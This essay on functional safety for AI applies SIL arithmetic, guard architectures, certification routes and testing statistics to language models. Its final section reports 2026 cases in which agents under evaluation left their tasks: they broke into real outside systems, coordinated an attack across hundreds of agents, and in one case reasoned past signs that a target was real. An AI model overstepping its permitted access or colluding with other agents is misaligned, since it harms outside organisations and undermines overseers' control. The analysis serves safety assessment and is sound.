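Even a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is hard to demonstrate by testing. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 34 years of continuous testing without a dangerous failure, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then.

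So suppose instead that the model is much worse and causes a demand every month. The trip now acts more than once a year, which puts it on the scale for high-demand use, and the requirement becomes a limit on its dangerous failures per hour:

10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

This is SIL 3, again at the strict end.

| Dangerous failures of the model | Demands on the trip per year | What the trip must achieve | SIL of the trip |
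|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (the model itself needs SIL 1) | 0.0088 | 1.1 failures in 100 demands | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.088 | 1.1 failures in 1,000 demands | 2 |
| One a month | 12 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 3 |
| One a day | 365 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 3 |

On these figures, the plant with the terrible model is as safe as the plant with the good one, provided that the owner pays for a SIL 3 trip. The frequent shutdowns are a commercial problem, because each one stops production, and few owners would want a reactor that shuts down every month, let alone every day.

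### Why the requirement stops rising

A model that fails every day needs no better a trip than one that fails every month, because there can't be more ruptures than breakdowns of the trip. A rupture needs a broken trip as well as a mistake by the model. If part of the trip breaks unnoticed and the model causes a demand only once in eleven years, the annual test will probably find the broken part first. If the model causes a demand every month, the rupture will usually come before the test, but each broken trip still leads to at most one rupture because the plant then stops for repairs.

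Let *D* be the number of demands per year and *T* the time in years between tests. If demands arrive at random and breakdowns of the trip are rare, the fraction of breakdowns that end in a rupture is

1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) ÷ (*DT*).

With annual tests, this fraction is about 4% if the model fails, and so places a demand on the trip, once in eleven years. It is 92% for monthly demands and 99.7% for daily ones. If demands rise from one in eleven years to one a month, the trip must therefore fail about 22 times less often. A further rise to daily demands tightens the requirement by only about another 9%. The SIL 3 figure above was calculated with this fraction set to 100%.

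Without a trip, the model itself could have no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the same limit as for the trip in high-demand use. An owner who assumes the worst about the model has moved the whole safety requirement onto the trip.

The calculation assumes that tests find every fault, that frequent use doesn't wear out the valve, and above all that a working trip can handle anything the model does. Suppose that in one demand out of 1,000, the model makes the pressure rise too fast for the valve to help. With monthly demands this causes

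12 × 0.001 = 0.012

ruptures a year, which is 120 times the tolerable rate, even if the trip never breaks. The risk no longer levels off either, because daily demands would cause 30 times as many ruptures as monthly ones. A design fault in the trip's software has the same effect if only certain patterns of pressure set it off.

Fowler expresses the distinction in an equation:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from wrong operation − risk from failure to operate.

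The maximum is what the safety function would achieve if it never failed. It depends only on what the function does and how well, so a higher SIL can't raise it. A bad model is therefore tolerable only if the trip can deal with its errors. Engineers can help ensure this, for example by fitting a feed pipe so narrow that no setting the model chooses can raise the pressure faster than the valve can respond.

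### Guards around a component that nobody trusts

The reactor design is one case of a more general method. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an approach in which engineers place as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with guards. A guard is a separate, simpler system that checks or overrides the output of an untrusted component, as the pressure trip does. The paper contrasts this with trying to assure the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. Many designs fall between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the AI. Engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

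Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards largely because testing provides stronger evidence of safety when engineers understand a system's design. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If they have also examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. A year without failure is therefore much stronger evidence for a simple trip than for a language model, because engineers cannot at present understand a learned component's design well enough, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

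Bloomfield and Rushby would put guards in layers. A guard may itself use some AI, for instance to recognise objects, if a simpler or differently built system guards it in turn. Engineers should build and assure the last guard by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider two ways to reduce the trust they place in guards that use AI. One is diversity, which means using components different enough that they are less likely to fail together. The other is "micro-ODDs", or very small ODDs. A small ODD should at least make testing easier. A guard that only has to recognise people in one loading bay under fixed lighting will meet far fewer conditions than one that has to recognise them in any street.

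Language models are harder to guard when they have no defined job. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system can tolerate faults only if its safety requirements are clear enough for errors to be detected. For AI with a specific function, they rely mainly on guards or backups to tolerate faults. For general-purpose AI such as language models, they rely more on resilience, which means recovering after a failure has done some damage. They say that resilience suits uses in which some failures are acceptable, but doesn't directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. An overdose, for example, could do a patient permanent harm.

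Engineers can put a guard on the model at the reactor because it has a specific function there and excess pressure is easy to define. The method therefore depends on a defined use almost as much as a safety case does, but engineers need to know much less about how well the model performs.

### Processes with no simple safe state

The trip makes the reactor safe by closing a valve and leaving it closed. But some reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops, so the protective system has to keep pumping coolant or inject a chemical that slows the reaction. HSE warns that such active protection relies heavily on utilities such as the power supply, and counts every utility the protection needs as part of the protective system. Engineers build such systems, so these reactions make the protective system more expensive but don't rule it out.

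An aircraft is much harder to guard than a train because it can't simply stop when something fails in flight. A guard that took over from a model at the controls would need to fly the aircraft at least as far as a runway. If engineers can build and certify such a guard, the airline may not need the model.

Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that shutting down can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because its guard raised a false alarm may cause a crash that wouldn't have happened without the guard. For the reactor, a false alarm mostly costs money, so engineers can set the pressure limit cautiously. For the car, they have to keep both false alarms and missed hazards rare, and a more sensitive guard usually misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms.

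### Guards that need AI to perceive danger

A pressure sensor gives the trip all the information it needs. But a guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge are difficult to determine without AI. They list assurance for AI-based perception among the subjects that still need research.

Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers apply many of the standard measures to reduce it. Under the more favourable assumption about the model, the reactor's trip can miss at most 1.1 in 1,000 demands, so only the best of these classifiers would be accurate enough to detect the danger, and even they would leave almost no allowance for valve failures. None would come close to SIL 4. Classifiers may well have improved since 2022, but a guard's developer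 would still have to demonstrate the lower error rate where the guard will be used.

Whether a guard needs AI depends partly on how much performance the owner will give up. Adler and Klaes mention a light barrier that shuts a machine down, which needs no AI because it only has to detect an interrupted beam. A mobile robot could similarly stop whenever anything came near it, but in a crowded warehouse it would hardly move. If the owner wants it to steer around people, its safety functions have to predict their speed and direction, and those predictions then need assurance too.

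The owner can also change the surroundings so that a simpler guard works. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Thick clothing might hide that heat, so a factory could restrict what its workers wear. Such rules are easier to enforce in a factory than on a street, and a micro-ODD is presumably easier to maintain in a factory for the same reason.

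### Harm through advice and text

The reactor's model can do damage only through the feed and the cooling, whereas a chatbot does harm when somebody believes its text or acts on it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may need to add phrases such as "is a lie" and "is biased" to the HAZOP list of deviations. Engineers can apply these phrases to a chatbot, but no available sensor detects lies. A second language model could check the first one's answers, but nobody knows how to certify the second one either.

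Guards work better when the text contains something a program can check, such as a dose. But a program that enforces a maximum dose wouldn't help a patient who receives a normal dose of a drug he shouldn't be taking. A simple guard can check less of the advice when more of its value depends on judgement.

### Failures that the model and the guard share

The reactor calculation multiplies the rate of demands by the probability that the trip fails, which is correct only if demands and trip failures are independent. HSE tells engineers to look for anything a protective system shares with the control system, including components, power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures. The IEC's table of contents for Part 5 of IEC 61508 lists a diagram of such shared failures.

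Suppose the owner saves money by connecting the model and the trip to the same pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the model keeps adding feed and the trip doesn't react. If a stuck sensor accounts for one in 100 of the model's 0.088 dangerous failures a year, it causes about 0.00088 ruptures a year, almost nine times the tolerable rate. A better valve would not prevent these ruptures.

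A language model can also link the reactor's controls to its trip in ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Engineers might use the same model to write the trip's software, calculate its pressure limit or plan its tests. If the model uses a wrong figure for the heat of the reaction, it could both overfeed the reactor and recommend too high a pressure limit. HSE recommends using different technology, manufacturers or software for separate protective systems. With a general-purpose model, engineers would also have to check which people and tools helped to design the trip.

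The same problem limits the use of two language models to guard each other. Fowler explains that if engineers can't show that the systems performing a safety function are independent, each must meet the highest SIL any of them needs. An owner therefore can't satisfy a demanding requirement by combining two weaker models that may make the same mistakes.

### Operators who rely on the model

A person can act as a guard too, though not a very reliable one. HSE says that engineers typically assume an operator will fail to respond correctly to one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim one in 100. If they claim a failure rate below one in ten, they must treat the alarm system and the operator as a safety-related system.

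Suppose the reactor also has an alarm that gives the operator time to correct the model before the pressure reaches the trip's limit. If the operator misses one in ten alarms, the trip faces 0.0088 demands a year instead of 0.088 and can fail on 1.1% of them, so the owner fits a SIL 1 trip. After several years in which the model has nearly always been right, the operator starts to assume the alarms are false and stops responding. All 0.088 demands now reach the SIL 1 trip, and the rate of ruptures rises to 10⁻³ a year, ten times what the owner can tolerate. No equipment has broken, and testing the trip wouldn't reveal the change.

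Operators' reliance on a language model will probably vary a great deal from plant to plant, but some existing practices would help to limit it. HSE passes on industry guidance that safety-related alarms should be independent of the process control system, and that operators should have a written response to each one that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An operator who asks the model what an alarm means has neither protection, because the model may have caused the problem and its explanation may differ each time.

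The reactor's owner can avoid the difficulty by claiming no risk reduction from the operator and fitting a SIL 2 trip from the start. A doctor who reads a diagnosis from a language model has no such trip to back her up. If she is the only safeguard, the safety claim rests on her judgement and on the model.

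## Whether general-purpose components can be certified

When a doctor has no other safeguard, the hospital can rely on a model's advice only if someone has shown that the model itself is dependable. According to Step 1 of the seven-step argument, nobody can show this for anything that lacks a defined function, operating domain and specification. The safety controller in the pressure trip looks like a counterexample, because its maker sells the same unit to refineries, bakeries and fairgrounds, and an assessor certified it before anyone knew who would buy it.

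### Parts without a final use

Certified general-purpose components are common. Siemens sells safety controllers that TÜV SÜD has certified for functions up to SIL 3. QNX has a similar certificate from TÜV Rheinland for a real-time operating system, which shares a processor's time among programs so that urgent ones run promptly. Arm sells a certified compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions.

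A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so an assessor rates a part's "systematic capability" instead, on a matching scale from 1 to 4. The rating is a measure of confidence that design faults in the part won't undermine a function with the same SIL number, as long as the buyer follows the part's safety manual. The manual describes what the part does, how it can fail and what the supplier has assumed about its use. A controller's manual might require the buyer to keep the cabinet below 60 °C and to wire the output so that a power cut closes the valve. The buyer still has to analyse the hazards, write the program for the plant and check that every assumption holds there.

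The controller has no defined use, but it does have a defined function. It reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs within a fixed time, and if it detects a fault in itself, it switches the outputs off. An engineer can test all of this without knowing what the controller will be used for. A general-purpose part can therefore have a specification even though nobody has chosen its use.

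A component that accepts unlimited input can also be certified. A compiler accepts any program, much as a language model accepts any text. But the standard for the programming language defines what a valid program means, so a tester can write one, work out what it should do and check whether the compiled version does it. IEC 61508 puts compilers in the strictest of its three classes of development tool because their errors can go straight into the safety software, but assessors still certify them.

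A language model perhaps most resembles the controller, with the prompt in place of the plant's program. A hospital could prompt the model to flag any dose above the maximum in the drug list, as an engineer programs the controller to close the valve at a set pressure. The engineer can look up what each instruction does, but the hospital has no such reference for its prompt and may find that rewording it changes the model's answers.

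### The safety element out of context

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a supplier can develop a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes what a plausible vehicle would require of the part, then designs and assesses the part against those assumptions. A carmaker that buys the part must check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one doesn't hold, someone must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the mismatch is harmless.

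On paper, ISO 26262 may offer the most promising route to certifying a learned component. Sovrano and Masetti found in 2022 that, unlike the other standards they examined, it did not mention AI and so did not advise against it.

In practice, certifying a general-purpose component is difficult even when the component is a motor. McDermid or one of his colleagues advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. A rear-wheel-drive car might have one on the axle or one for each rear wheel. McDermid and colleagues found that dealing with this variety was more complex than analysing an actual design, because the supplier has to consider every way someone might use the part.

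If the motor suddenly braked while driving the rear axle, it would slow both wheels together, and the car would probably stay roughly straight. If it drove a single wheel, it would slow one side of the car and could pull it towards oncoming traffic. The supplier can design for the worst arrangement, which makes the motor too expensive for some customers, or set separate conditions for each arrangement. With four arrangements and, say, five kinds of fault, there are 20 cases to analyse. Analysing them is tedious, but the supplier can list them all, whereas nobody can list all the arrangements in which people might use a language model.

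A supplier could still guarantee one of a model's abilities, such as reading printed drug labels, under stated assumptions. Adler and Klaes propose safety arguments in which each supplier guarantees something about a component if certain assumptions hold, and the manufacturer matches the guarantees of one component to the needs of the next. In their example, a component reports whether a worker is in a given area, and the guarantee could be that its report is always correct if the assumptions hold.

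No supplier of a learned component could honestly promise that it will always work correctly, so the guarantee would have to be an error rate, which depends on how often each kind of input turns up. The buyer of a controller can check the cabinet's temperature with a thermometer, but the buyer of the label reader would have to show that its labels resemble the supplier's test labels in every way that affects the errors, and nobody knows all of these. The guarantee would also cover only label reading, leaving the rest of the model uncertified.

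### Three routes for existing software

No large language model now on sale was developed to IEC 61508. The same is true of much other software, and Part 3 of the standard gives three routes for reusing existing software in a safety function. On every route, the developer must supply a safety manual precise enough for an assessor to judge a specific safety function that depends on the software.

Route 1S, compliant development, requires developers to have followed the standard from the start. This route could work for a future model if anyone worked out what compliant training would look like.

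Route 2S, "proven in use", requires the developer to show from records of past operation that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. The standard allows this only for an element whose functions are restricted and clearly specified, and only if past conditions of use were close enough to those of the new application, so having hundreds of millions of users is not sufficient. A general-purpose model fails the first condition almost by definition, but a frozen version used for a single task might meet both.

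Route 3S is the assessment of non-compliant development. The developer reconstructs the missing evidence, including a specification for the new application as precise as new software would require, a documented design, and systematic review and testing of all the code. The developer must also identify every credible way the software could fail. If the software has functions that the safety system doesn't need, the developer must show that they won't interfere.

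A model's generality does make that last condition harder to meet. An engineer who needs only part of an operating system can often build it without the rest. But when a hospital uses a language model only to compare doses, almost all of the model's functions are unneeded, and nobody knows how to remove them cleanly or prove that they will stay inactive.

### The attempts on Linux

Linux is probably the closest precedent. It is general-purpose and enormous, thousands of people wrote it without a safety standard in mind, and it changes all the time. A 2002 study by CSE International for the British safety regulator, HSE, concluded that Linux was broadly suitable for many applications at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and that SIL 3 might be possible with more evidence.

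Turning that judgement into a certificate proved much harder. In the 2010s SIL2LinuxMP, a project under the industry association OSADL, tried to certify a restricted Linux system at SIL 2 through route 3S. Its engineers looked for evidence in the history of the kernel, the core of Linux, which records who proposed and reviewed each change. The project ended without a certificate. In 2019 the Linux Foundation started the ELISA project to develop shared methods and tools, leaving companies to seek certificates for their own products.

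In 2025 Red Hat announced that the assessor exida had certified its Linux-based operating system for vehicles as a safety element out of context at ASIL B, the second lowest of the four levels in ISO 26262. Getting from a favourable study to a certificate of this kind had taken more than twenty years, and the certificate covers Red Hat's version under stated assumptions, not Linux in general.

It seems rash to say that language models are uncertifiable in principle, since the same claim about Linux in 2018 would have been wrong. But the engineers who worked on Linux could read its source code, see why each line was there, switch off what they didn't need and rely on documented behaviour for the rest. A hospital that buys access to a language model can do none of these things, and even the model's developer can do very little of this with its weights.

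### Sorting AI by technology and use

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, for its classes of AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by technology class and by usage level, which is the role the AI plays in relation to a safety function. It doesn't treat generality as a category. The examples in the right-hand column of this table apply the usage levels to language models.

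| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act automatically on its decisions | A model that decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but with no automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the trip |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that writes the trip's code |
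| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions possible | A model that helps to design an alarm for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that controls the reactor's feed |
| D | Outside it, and so well separated that it has no effect | A model that searches maintenance documents |

As in the draft third edition, existing standards are enough for class I, class II needs extra requirements, and no adequate methods are known for class III. ISO/IEC therefore offers no way to use class III technology at levels A1 to C, but any class is acceptable at level D.

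One system can contain components of different classes. According to ISO/IEC, the ordinary program libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be class II or III. A large language model is a deep learning model, so it is probably class II or III.

A model with no stated use would almost certainly be class III. The first criterion ISO/IEC suggests for test data is that they cover every scenario identified in the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of each. Without a stated use there is no hazard analysis, so a tester can't tell which scenarios the data must cover. The hospital's dose checker is closer to meeting this criterion, because the hospital can list the ways to miss an overdose and collect examples of each. But it would be hard to show that the tests meet a further criterion, that they be large and varied enough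 to cover the possible states of the trained system. An assessor could reasonably put the checker in either class.

The class is supposed to describe the technology, but it depends partly on the use, and ISO/IEC says that engineers should select the required properties case by case. According to ISO/IEC, a learned component could also move to class I if analysis made its behaviour completely explainable to people, and engineers could then in theory treat it like ordinary software. This suggests that being learned is a more basic obstacle than being general-purpose, since a small, single-purpose network would have to meet the same condition.

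### The line between levels C and D

At levels C and D the model is outside the safety function, as it was at the reactor's controls. Under IEC 61508, an owner can leave an ordinary controller uncertified if the dangerous failure rate claimed for it is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. ISO/IEC is stricter, at least on a literal reading. Its example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which the reactor's model does. If the model is also class III, the owner has no known method for it.

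The owner could argue that level D applies because the trip is designed for the worst the model could do, and nothing the model does can weaken the trip. This seems reasonable, provided that the trip can handle every demand. A technical report can't override the standard, but engineers will look to the report for guidance, and two careful engineers could disagree about which level applies.

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) design a learned system to help operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one part of the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast as a map with confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown, run by a conventional safety controller, acts when the gas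 reaches about 4% in air, the lowest concentration that can burn.

Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D because the shutdown doesn't depend on it. But they built the system so that operators could act before the shutdown has to. If it works, it will lower the demand rate on the shutdown, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C. Level D is defensible if the shutdown's designers don't count on the forecasts to reduce demands. If they fit a weaker shutdown because they expect operators to prevent most demands, safety depends on the forecasts and level D no longer fits.

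### The successor to the technical report

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to replace this guidance with requirements, which a technical specification can contain but a technical report can't. It does not seem to have been published yet. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues described it as a committee draft and wrote that no standard existed for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

BSI's reason for the work is that the general functional safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The specification has three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures, among other things, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI that engineers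 use to design or verify safety functions. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples.

These descriptions list subjects but give no thresholds, so they don't show how much evidence a class II component will need. But according to DIN's entry for Part 1, developers should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards. They will presumably still need a hazard analysis and a target SIL, so the specification is unlikely to help certify a model with no stated use.

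### Counting trials without a failure

Proof from use is attractive for language models because it doesn't require anyone to understand them. Solving the pressure trip's equation, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, for the number of trials *n* at any failure probability *p* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*,

so a tester who wants 95% confidence needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. For rates per hour, the same formula gives the number of hours.

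| Failure rate to rule out | Testing without a failure | Time with one copy | Copies needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | – | – |
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | – | – |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 69 |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years | About 68,000 |

After a single failure, the tester can still rule out a failure rate of 10⁻², but needs about 470 demands in total instead of 300. If the developer fixes the fault, the tester has a new version and strictly should start again.

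Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach runs out for the most demanding targets. In *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered somebody who starts with no particular opinion about a program's failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of another *s* hours without one at

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

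This is why Bloomfield and Rushby give even odds that a program will run without failure for another period as long as its test. After one year without failure, the chance of ten more such years is only 1 in 11, and 95% confidence in one more year requires 19 years of failure-free testing. Someone who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more from the same test. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that a modest test can justify extreme confidence only for someone who was almost that confident beforehand.

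Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a failure occurs on average once every 10¹⁰ hours of operation, so even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also rejected combining several programs written by different teams and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

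### Thousands of copies at once

Butler and Finelli were thinking of flight computers, each of which needs an aircraft, or a good simulation of one, for testing. A developer can easily run a hundred thousand copies of a language model. All copies have the same systematic faults, so running a thousand of them for an hour is as informative as running one for a thousand hours, if the inputs are equally varied. Testing a thousand new valves for an hour would reveal much less, because a valve can wear out in its tenth year.

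Three days of use without a complaint would not show that a chatbot is fit to control a railway, even if it had enough users to reach the required number of operating hours. If the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems each spent an hour a week on the same version, they would take about three days to accumulate the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

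Part 7 of IEC 61508 has an annex on this kind of statistical evidence, intended for operating systems, compilers and similar software. The annex requires test cases to occur in the same proportions as real demands, runs to be independent, and the tester to be able to detect any failure. A popular chatbot meets none of these conditions for railway use.

**Changed versions.** A count of successes applies only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, 69 copies can finish the test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in that time, but the supplier then withdraws the version just as the evidence is complete. No one can assume that the new version is at least as good, because training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, as ISO/IEC notes.

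A failure rate measured on one mix of inputs may not hold for another. Suppose the hospital's model catches every overdose in adults' prescriptions but misses one in ten in children's, and children account for one overdose in 10,000. If the hospital tests the model on 3,000 randomly chosen overdoses, the model has a 97% chance of catching them all, and the hospital would then conclude that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the hospital later opens a children's ward and children come to account for one overdose in ten, the unchanged model will miss one in 100, ten times the limit the hospital thought it had established. An attacker can shift the inputs much further by sending only cases on which the model fails.

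**Undetected failures.** If staff notice only one missed overdose in 50, then 3,000 overdoses without a reported miss show only that the model misses fewer than one in 20. If nobody knows what share staff notice, the record puts no limit on the miss rate. To count failures, a tester needs what ISO/IEC calls a test oracle, a source of information for determining whether each test passed. The hospital can build one for doses by having pharmacists check every case, but it is hard to imagine one for a chatbot's advice on a marriage or a business plan.

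### How reliable models are on one fixed task

A tester can get useful figures when the model version is frozen, the task is narrow and there is a reliable way to check the answers. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a test of six language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. The models read a description of a machine hazard and decided how dependable the protection must be, on a scale from a to e. Safety engineers do this task themselves, using simple rules. They judge whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed and whether they could avoid the hazard, then use a chart to convert the three answers into a level.

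When the prompt contained the rules, the models were close to perfect on hazards described in standard wording and also did well on descriptions that engineers had written in their own words. When the models reasoned freely instead, their results were unstable, they tended to set the level too high, and they took two to ten times as long. They reliably caught the rare level e hazards, where a mistake matters most, only when the prompt contained the rules.

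The model's dependability therefore varied with its prompt, so a certificate would have to specify the prompt as well as the model version. The figures also have to come from enough cases. An open dataset of such hazards contains 7,800 scenarios, and a perfect score would rule out an error rate above about one in 2,600. That limit would hold only where hazards occur in the same proportions as in the dataset, which is not a random sample of hazards in real factories.

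Narrow models also make errors. Flehmig and colleagues report an average error of about 0.018 in their forecasts of hydrogen concentration, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If these figures are fractions of the air by volume, as they appear to be, the average error is nearly half the lowest concentration at which hydrogen can burn. An assessor would need to know how often the forecasts miss a dangerous build-up, which an average doesn't show.

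Even a low enough failure probability might not qualify a component for a SIL, because the standards' probability targets are for hardware. For software, the standards prescribe development methods instead, and as Adler and Klaes point out, they don't define a way to measure how well those methods work. The annex in Part 7 is a partial exception, but it offers guidance and does not replace the other requirements.

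Nobody has measured how effective the conventional methods are, so nobody can show that a new method for AI is as effective at the same SIL. But a hospital whose frozen model caught 3,000 out of 3,000 overdoses would have direct evidence of a kind that the makers of much certified software have never had to produce.

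## Whether a defined use confines what the model does

A hospital that tests a frozen model on 3,000 overdoses learns a good deal about how well the model checks doses, but nothing about what the same model does for the supplier's other customers or what it might do if the hospital later gave it a login and network access. Opponents of approving one use at a time can therefore object that some hazards come with the model, regardless of the approved use.

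### Hazards that exist before anyone chooses a use

McDermid and colleagues count two kinds of hazard as upstream: harmful help, such as telling someone how to make a bomb or a biological weapon, and unsanctioned action, such as evading human control. AI companies' frameworks mostly deal with upstream hazards. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has thresholds for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, help people develop biological threats, automate cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research.

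Safety engineers have no ready category for correct answers that could enable harm. In a HAZOP, they ask how an output could deviate from what was intended, and a correct answer to a question about a pathogen doesn't deviate from anything. McDermid and colleagues suggest using the category "particular risk", which means a single failure with far-reaching effects. Their example is a jet engine that bursts out of its casing and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. An analyst who studied each line separately might conclude that the aircraft could survive losing any one of them, and miss the event that cuts them all.

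An upstream hazard can arise without a malicious user. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport went wrong in the same way at the same time. If rail, air and ferry companies all built their booking systems on one model, each system could pass its own assessment, and no single-sector regulator would be looking for the shared failure.

Context still matters upstream. A model that acquires computing power to run copies of itself might use it to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer, and McDermid and colleagues say that a downstream engineer can't judge the risk without knowing which. The difference seems to be mostly in who controls the context, since the hospital controls it for the dose checker but no customer controls what strangers do with the same model.

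### What one customer's ODD covers

If the hospital builds its dose checker so that it can only show a warning or show nothing, nobody can use the checker to get advice about weapons. But anyone with an account on the supplier's chatbot can still ask the same model for that advice, because the hospital's ODD lists wards, patients and prescription forms and doesn't restrict anyone outside the hospital. If the supplier has published the model for download, the supplier can't restrict its use either.

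McDermid and colleagues distinguish products that a company builds on a general-purpose model from direct use, in which people apply the model to whatever they like. The company can write an operational design domain (ODD) for its product and defend it to a regulator. Direct use has no such company behind it, so McDermid and colleagues would have a national AI regulator concentrate on direct use.

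Upstream hazards show that approving each use isn't enough, but they don't show that it is pointless. Similarly, a quarry needs a safe plan for blasting, and governments separately control who may buy explosives. A good blasting plan doesn't justify selling explosives to everybody, but it is still useful even though it can't stop a bomber. The hospital's assessor can likewise approve the dose checker without deciding whether the model should be on sale at all, which is the subject of Russell's case against release.

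Changes that make the general model safer can still make a defined use less safe. If the supplier trains a new version to refuse questions about lethal doses, the dose checker may start refusing to process prescriptions for strong painkillers, and so miss overdoses.

### Agents that left their assigned tasks

The hospital also needs to know whether the model will stay within the approved use. This is hardly a concern for the dose checker, where the model can only turn a warning on or off, but it matters a great deal for an agent that can run programs, open files and send requests to other computers.

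In 2026, agents being tested reached real outside systems that nobody had told them to touch. A test is a defined use, with a stated task and environment, so these cases are fairly direct evidence about whether a defined use confines a model.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and cut the test environment off from the internet, except for a channel for installing software. The models still got out and searched for solutions to their exercises. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

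OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that most of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many already had the answer but kept working for days because they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject it.

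*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Others refused, and OpenAI quotes some that called the activity unethical.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations across six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic's instructions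 also set no limit on where the models could look.

The three Claude models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

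Not every case involved a mistake about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

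### Declaring a limit and enforcing it

Anthropic's tests had a declared operational design domain (ODD), but nobody enforced it. One stated condition, "no internet access", was false. When the manual for a safety controller requires the cabinet to stay below 60 °C, the buyer is expected to measure the temperature. Nobody made the equivalent check in these tests. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

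The false statement probably made things worse. The models had been told they could not reach any real systems, so they treated the ones they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Engineers often write an ODD as facts about the operating conditions, which works when another engineer will check them. An agent given the same text may act as if anything it can reach is allowed.

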